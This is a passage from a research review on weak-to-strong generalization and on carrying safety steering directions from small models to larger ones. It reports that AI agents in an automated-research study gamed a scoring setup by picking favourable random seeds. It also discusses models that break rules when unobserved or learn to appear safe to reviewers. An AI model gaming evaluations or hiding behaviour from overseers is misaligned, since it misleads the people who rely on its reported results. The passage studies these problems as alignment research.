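Later theory supports the worry about imitation and implies that more labels from a poor supervisor can't make up for the lack of a better one. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) derives a bound in which the student improves early and then levels off at a point that depends on the supervisor's noise. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) predicts that the gain peaks at an intermediate number of labels, and cites experiments by Busbridge and colleagues (2025) in which more labels eventually eliminated the gain. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training too long on weak labels.

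An alternative is to discard the weak model's labels that are most likely to be wrong. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network to predict, from the weak model's last-layer activation, whether the model's answer was correct, and kept only the highest-scoring answers. They trained the network on one set of multiple-choice questions and used it to filter answers to five others. Students trained on the filtered answers did about as well as students trained on correct answers in five of eight comparisons, and better in one. The method still needs correct answers for some similar questions, though Uzunoğlu and colleagues say these are often available for easier tasks of the same kind. It also became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple choice to chess.

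Their figures also reveal a weakness of PGR as a measure. When OLMo2-1B supervised OLMo2-13B, average accuracy was:

| Model and training | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| 1B supervisor | 43.1% | 0 |
| 13B, no training | 73.8% | 0.81 |
| 13B, unfiltered labels | 74.7% | 0.83 |
| 13B, filtered labels | 80.9% | 0.99 |
| 13B, correct labels | 81.2% | 1 |

The PGR column is calculated from the accuracies. The 13B model would have recovered 81% of the gap with no guidance, and the unfiltered labels raise that only to 83%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure improvement over the untrained student, which gives 12% for the unfiltered labels and 96% for the filtered ones. Tests of a transported steering direction need the same baseline, because a large model may be safer than a small one before steering.

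AI agents that searched for better training methods recently achieved a much higher PGR than human researchers did. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat to supervise Qwen3-4B-Base on a task similar to reward modelling. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents then reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, the agents' best method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding.

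The 0.97 is probably somewhat too high, because the agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. Wen and colleagues report that the agents exploited this by picking favourable random seeds. When the researchers tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, the score rose by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. Anthropic describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the full write-up its PGR was 0.78. The trial therefore doesn't show how the best method would do in a production model.

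One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, uses the large model's own activations to help decide which of the small model's labels to trust during training. Without using any labels, it searches the activations for a direction that separates true statements from false ones. The search cannot determine which end of the direction means "true", so the method picks the end that agrees with most of the small model's labels. It then gives more weight to training examples where the direction and the label agree.

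A team can also develop a training method on a small model and then use it on a larger one. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents develop methods to reduce problems such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Here the small model is a test bed and gives the larger model no labels or directions.

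### Adjusting the large model's output probabilities

A second kind of guidance needs no training of the large model. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, call it emulated fine-tuning, and Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, call it proxy-tuning. Both take a small model before and after fine-tuning and compare the probabilities that the two versions give to each possible next token. They then multiply the large model's probabilities by the ratio:

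p(token) ∝ p_large(token) × p_tuned(token) / p_untuned(token)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose the next token decides whether the model refuses or complies. The large model gives refusing a probability of 0.4 and complying 0.6. The small model gives each 0.5 before safety training, and 0.8 and 0.2 after it. The products are

refuse: 0.4 × 0.8/0.5 = 0.64

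comply: 0.6 × 0.2/0.5 = 0.24

Dividing each by their sum, 0.88, gives about 0.73 and 0.27. Safety training multiplied the small model's odds of refusing by four, from 1:1 to 4:1, and the method does the same to the large model's odds, from 2:3 to 8:3. If the large model's probability of refusing had been only 1%, multiplying its odds by four would have raised that to about 4%, so the method usually changes a confident large model's probabilities only slightly.

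Mitchell and colleagues justify the formula by treating fine-tuning as the pursuit of a reward r under a penalty for moving away from the original model. In suitable units, the best solution is

p_tuned = p_untuned × exp(r)

so r is the logarithm of the ratio. Any fine-tuned model fits this description for some r. The uncertain step is applying the small model's r to a large model, which might have learned something different from the same training.

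Liu and colleagues guided the untuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with the untuned and chat versions of the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Test | 7B chat | 70B untuned | 70B guided | 70B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic continuations of hateful text (lower is better) | 0.0% | 67.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TruthfulQA, written answers both true and informative | 81.3% | 53.9% | 85.1% | 79.6% |
| TruthfulQA, multiple choice | 55.9% | 42.3% | 59.2% | 68.3% |
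| Arithmetic word problems | 23.0% | 9.6% | 32.0% | 51.8% |
| Following instructions, win rate | 82.5% | 3.7% | 88.0% | 90.4% |

"Tuning Language Models by Proxy" reports that guidance from a 7B chat model closed 88% of the gap between the untuned and chat versions of the 70B model, averaged over five tests. That figure includes gains the 7B chat model could already achieve alone. Performance gap recovered (PGR), which measures improvement from the 7B chat model's score, is only 0.27 for multiple choice, 0.31 for arithmetic and 0.70 for following instructions.

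The 7B chat model does at least as well as the 70B one on toxicity and written truthfulness, so there is no gap to recover on either. These results show that a small model's safety training can carry over to a larger model, and the reduction in toxicity is as large as it could be. They don't show that the combination can be safer than the small model on problems the small model handles badly. When Liu and colleagues used a small coding model as the guide, the combination solved 50.6% of the problems in one data-science test, fewer than the 53.6% the guide solved alone. The untuned 70B model solved 43.9%, and a 70B model trained directly on code solved 67.6%.

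Mitchell and colleagues found that the large model contributes mainly knowledge. Guided large models closed nearly 70% of the gap in factual accuracy between small and large fine-tuned models, but generally less of the gap in helpfulness. In a safety experiment, they fine-tuned one 7B model to be helpful and another to be harmless, then mixed the two rewards in different proportions as the guided model generated text. Guiding an untuned 70B model instead of an untuned 7B one improved the available trade-offs between helpful and harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4. The mixture can be adjusted without retraining, as can the strength of a steering direction.

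Each token requires one run of the large model and two of the small one. With models of 70 and 7 billion parameters, this takes about 20% more computation than running the large model alone, although the slowdown can be greater in practice. On one set of questions, Mitchell and colleagues measured 6.1 tokens per second for the combination and 9.3 for the 70B chat model. They raised the combination's speed to 15.1 tokens per second by letting the small tuned model draft several tokens at a time for the other models to check. This works because the small tuned model and the combination agree on most tokens.

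The basic method also requires a shared vocabulary, so that every token has a probability in all three models. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) removes this requirement by combining predictions for bytes instead of tokens. Guiding the untuned Llama-3.1-8B with two versions of OLMo2-1B gave better results than using either the untuned Llama or the tuned OLMo2-1B alone.

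### How the three methods differ

| | Labels | Output probabilities | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the large model | Ability to train it | Its probabilities for all tokens | Ability to read and change its activations |
| What runs for each answer | The large model | The large model and two small ones | The large model, with a vector added |
| Do the large model's weights change? | Yes | No | No |
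| What the small model contributes | An answer to each training example | A new adjustment at each token | One direction, fixed in advance |

Access to output probabilities is the easiest of these for an outsider to get. Liu and colleagues applied a version of their method to GPT-3.5 using only the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each step, though they did this to update the model's knowledge of recent events, not to make it safer.

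The methods also differ in when they use the small models. An output-probability method runs them on every request. If safety training has barely changed their answer to a new kind of dangerous request, the ratio stays near 1 and the large model becomes little more likely to refuse. With a transported direction, the small model never processes the request, so the method could help even where the small model would respond wrongly, if the large model's later layers respond to the direction appropriately. However, a fixed direction pushes the large model just as hard on harmless requests unless a separate mechanism controls when to apply it.

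Only labels offer an obvious way to gain ability over several steps. On chess puzzles, Burns and colleagues had a small model supervise a slightly larger one, which then supervised the next, and the largest students did better than when the smallest model supervised them directly. The same approach helped little on language tasks and not at all in reward modelling. Uzunoğlu and colleagues report that improvements accumulate over such a chain if the labels are filtered at each step.

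A chain of transfer maps cannot improve a direction in the same way. If A₁ maps from a small model to a medium one and A₂ from the medium model to a large one, the combined map A₂A₁ is also a linear map from small to large. Least squares already finds the linear map with the lowest error on the fitting texts, so the combined map can't fit them any better. Its outputs also can't span more dimensions than the smallest model has. To benefit from the medium model, a team would have to use it to find a better direction, for instance by collecting new examples from it, before mapping that direction to the large model.

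### Can transfer help people supervise stronger models?

Singh writes in *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* that researchers have no proven way to keep AI systems aligned once they are more capable than their supervisors. In 2023, OpenAI's Superalignment team, which has since collapsed, set out to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as people. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, still considers this much easier than aligning a superhuman system directly. Under his plan, people would first have to supervise a model about as capable as they are, so the capability gap between supervisor and model would be smaller.

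Activation transfer can let people find a safety direction without having to judge the large model's behaviour. They could study a small model whose answers they can still evaluate, find a direction that makes it safer, and convert that direction for use in the large model with a map fitted on harmless text, as Bonás and colleagues did. This requires no unsafe answers from the large model, which is an advantage if that model rarely misbehaves or misbehaves in ways people overlook.

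A direction also tolerates some kinds of mistake in the supervision. Suppose a share e of the labels are wrong at random, in two groups of equal size whose true averages are h₁ and h₀. The difference between the mislabelled groups is

((1 − e)h₁ + e h₀) − ((1 − e)h₀ + e h₁) = (1 − 2e)(h₁ − h₀)

If a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, the direction is 60% as long but points the same way, and rescaling restores its length. Systematic mistakes can change where it points. For example, if reviewers tend to approve unsafe answers that are long and confident, the direction will point partly towards length and confidence. Burns and colleagues make a similar point about label training, where a weak supervisor's errors depend on the example and are much harder to correct than random ones.

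A single direction has too few numbers to memorise a supervisor's individual errors, but it may also have too few to represent the right concept. On some of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues trained a linear probe on the large model's final activations, using correct labels. It averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for fine-tuning the whole model. Probes and steering directions do different jobs, but the result suggests that one direction may miss some of the information a large model has about a task. When they first fine-tuned the model on weak labels, a probe trained on correct labels reached 78%. Fine-tuning on weak labels therefore made the concept easier to find with a linear method, and a team willing to change the weights might combine the two methods.

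#### Someone still has to judge the large model

Current transfer methods need the target's activations, and some also use judgements of its behaviour to choose the layer or strength. The need for activations is a problem for outside auditors but hardly for the developer, who has full access. The need for judgements is more serious, because transfer was supposed to spare people from judging the larger model's behaviour. A much more capable model might make unsafe tool calls that its judges can't recognise, so they would count none. Bonás and colleagues also counted no unsafe calls for Qwen3.5-27B in their development data, and their selection rule correctly left it unsteered. The same rule would wrongly leave the more capable model unsteered.

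A team could instead choose the strength by its side effects on neutral text, as Sadeghi and Becker did. This limits the damage steering can do to ordinary answers but doesn't show whether the model has become safer. The team could also choose the strength on tasks that people can still judge, then use it on harder ones. But the side effects may be different on harder tasks. Vitenko and Raj both found losses on difficult problems that easier tests had missed. It is also unknown whether the safety benefit would carry over. *Do Models Share Safety Representations?* (2026), which transfers safety directions between image and video generators, warns that these directions can be miscalibrated and recommends testing them in each model.

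#### The large model may supply a direction itself

In PRISM, native directions were about as good as transported ones, so it isn't clear why anyone would use a map. People can find a native direction using only the small model's behaviour. If they can judge the small model's answers, they can run those answers through the large model and take the difference between its average activations for safe and unsafe ones. This weakens one argument for transfer, that a native direction needs its own examples and people may be unable to label the behaviour of a model they don't understand.

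Transfer may still be useful in some cases, because reading another model's unsafe answer may produce different activations from being about to give one. A direction taken from the small model's activations just before it acts might capture the decision better, and a map could transfer that direction to the large model. A useful experiment would steer one large model with the transported direction, a native direction from the small model's labelled answers, and a native direction from the large model's own correctly labelled behaviour. If the first two work equally well, the map adds little.

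#### The small model may lack what matters

The small model has no direction for a concept it never learned, or for a hidden behaviour that arose only in the large model's training, such as breaking a rule when it detects that nobody is checking.

The usual reply, which comes from the theory of label training, is that the large model may already have the concept, so the small one only has to identify it. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) assumes that the strong model knows the relevant features from its earlier training. If so, a rough direction for honesty could trigger a much richer concept of honesty in the large model. It might even suppress a hidden behaviour that the small model lacks, if that behaviour depends on the same features as ordinary dishonesty. The reply is plausible for broad concepts, but it gives little reassurance about a behaviour with a separate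 cause.

Label training has a related limit. Uzunoğlu and colleagues cite work showing that weak labels can omit parts of a task that the weak model does not represent. But a student trained on labels can still develop its own version of the concept, whereas the map fixes the transported direction.

Even when both models have the concept, the transferred direction may represent a closely related one. Burns and colleagues warn that superhuman models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so training on human labels might teach them to reproduce human judgments instead of using their own knowledge. Suppose a large model represents both whether an action is safe and whether a human reviewer would call it safe. The two nearly always agree in ordinary text, so a map fitted on that text may send a safety direction to a mixture of them. Steering would then make the model both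 safer and better at appearing safe. To separate the two, the fitting texts would have to include cases where the reviewer is wrong, and someone would need to recognise those cases.

Existing experiments on activation transfer hardly test this, because they use behaviours that people or other AI models can judge. Burns and colleagues note a similar problem in their own work, because their large models' training data probably included human writing about many of the test tasks. Refusal and truthfulness also appear in human writing. A closer test would use questions that the small model often gets wrong and the large model can answer, and would hide the correct answers from everyone who builds the direction. If the large model can answer correctly but gives false answers that please the user, a direction from the small model should make it give the true answer more often, including on questions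 the small model gets wrong.
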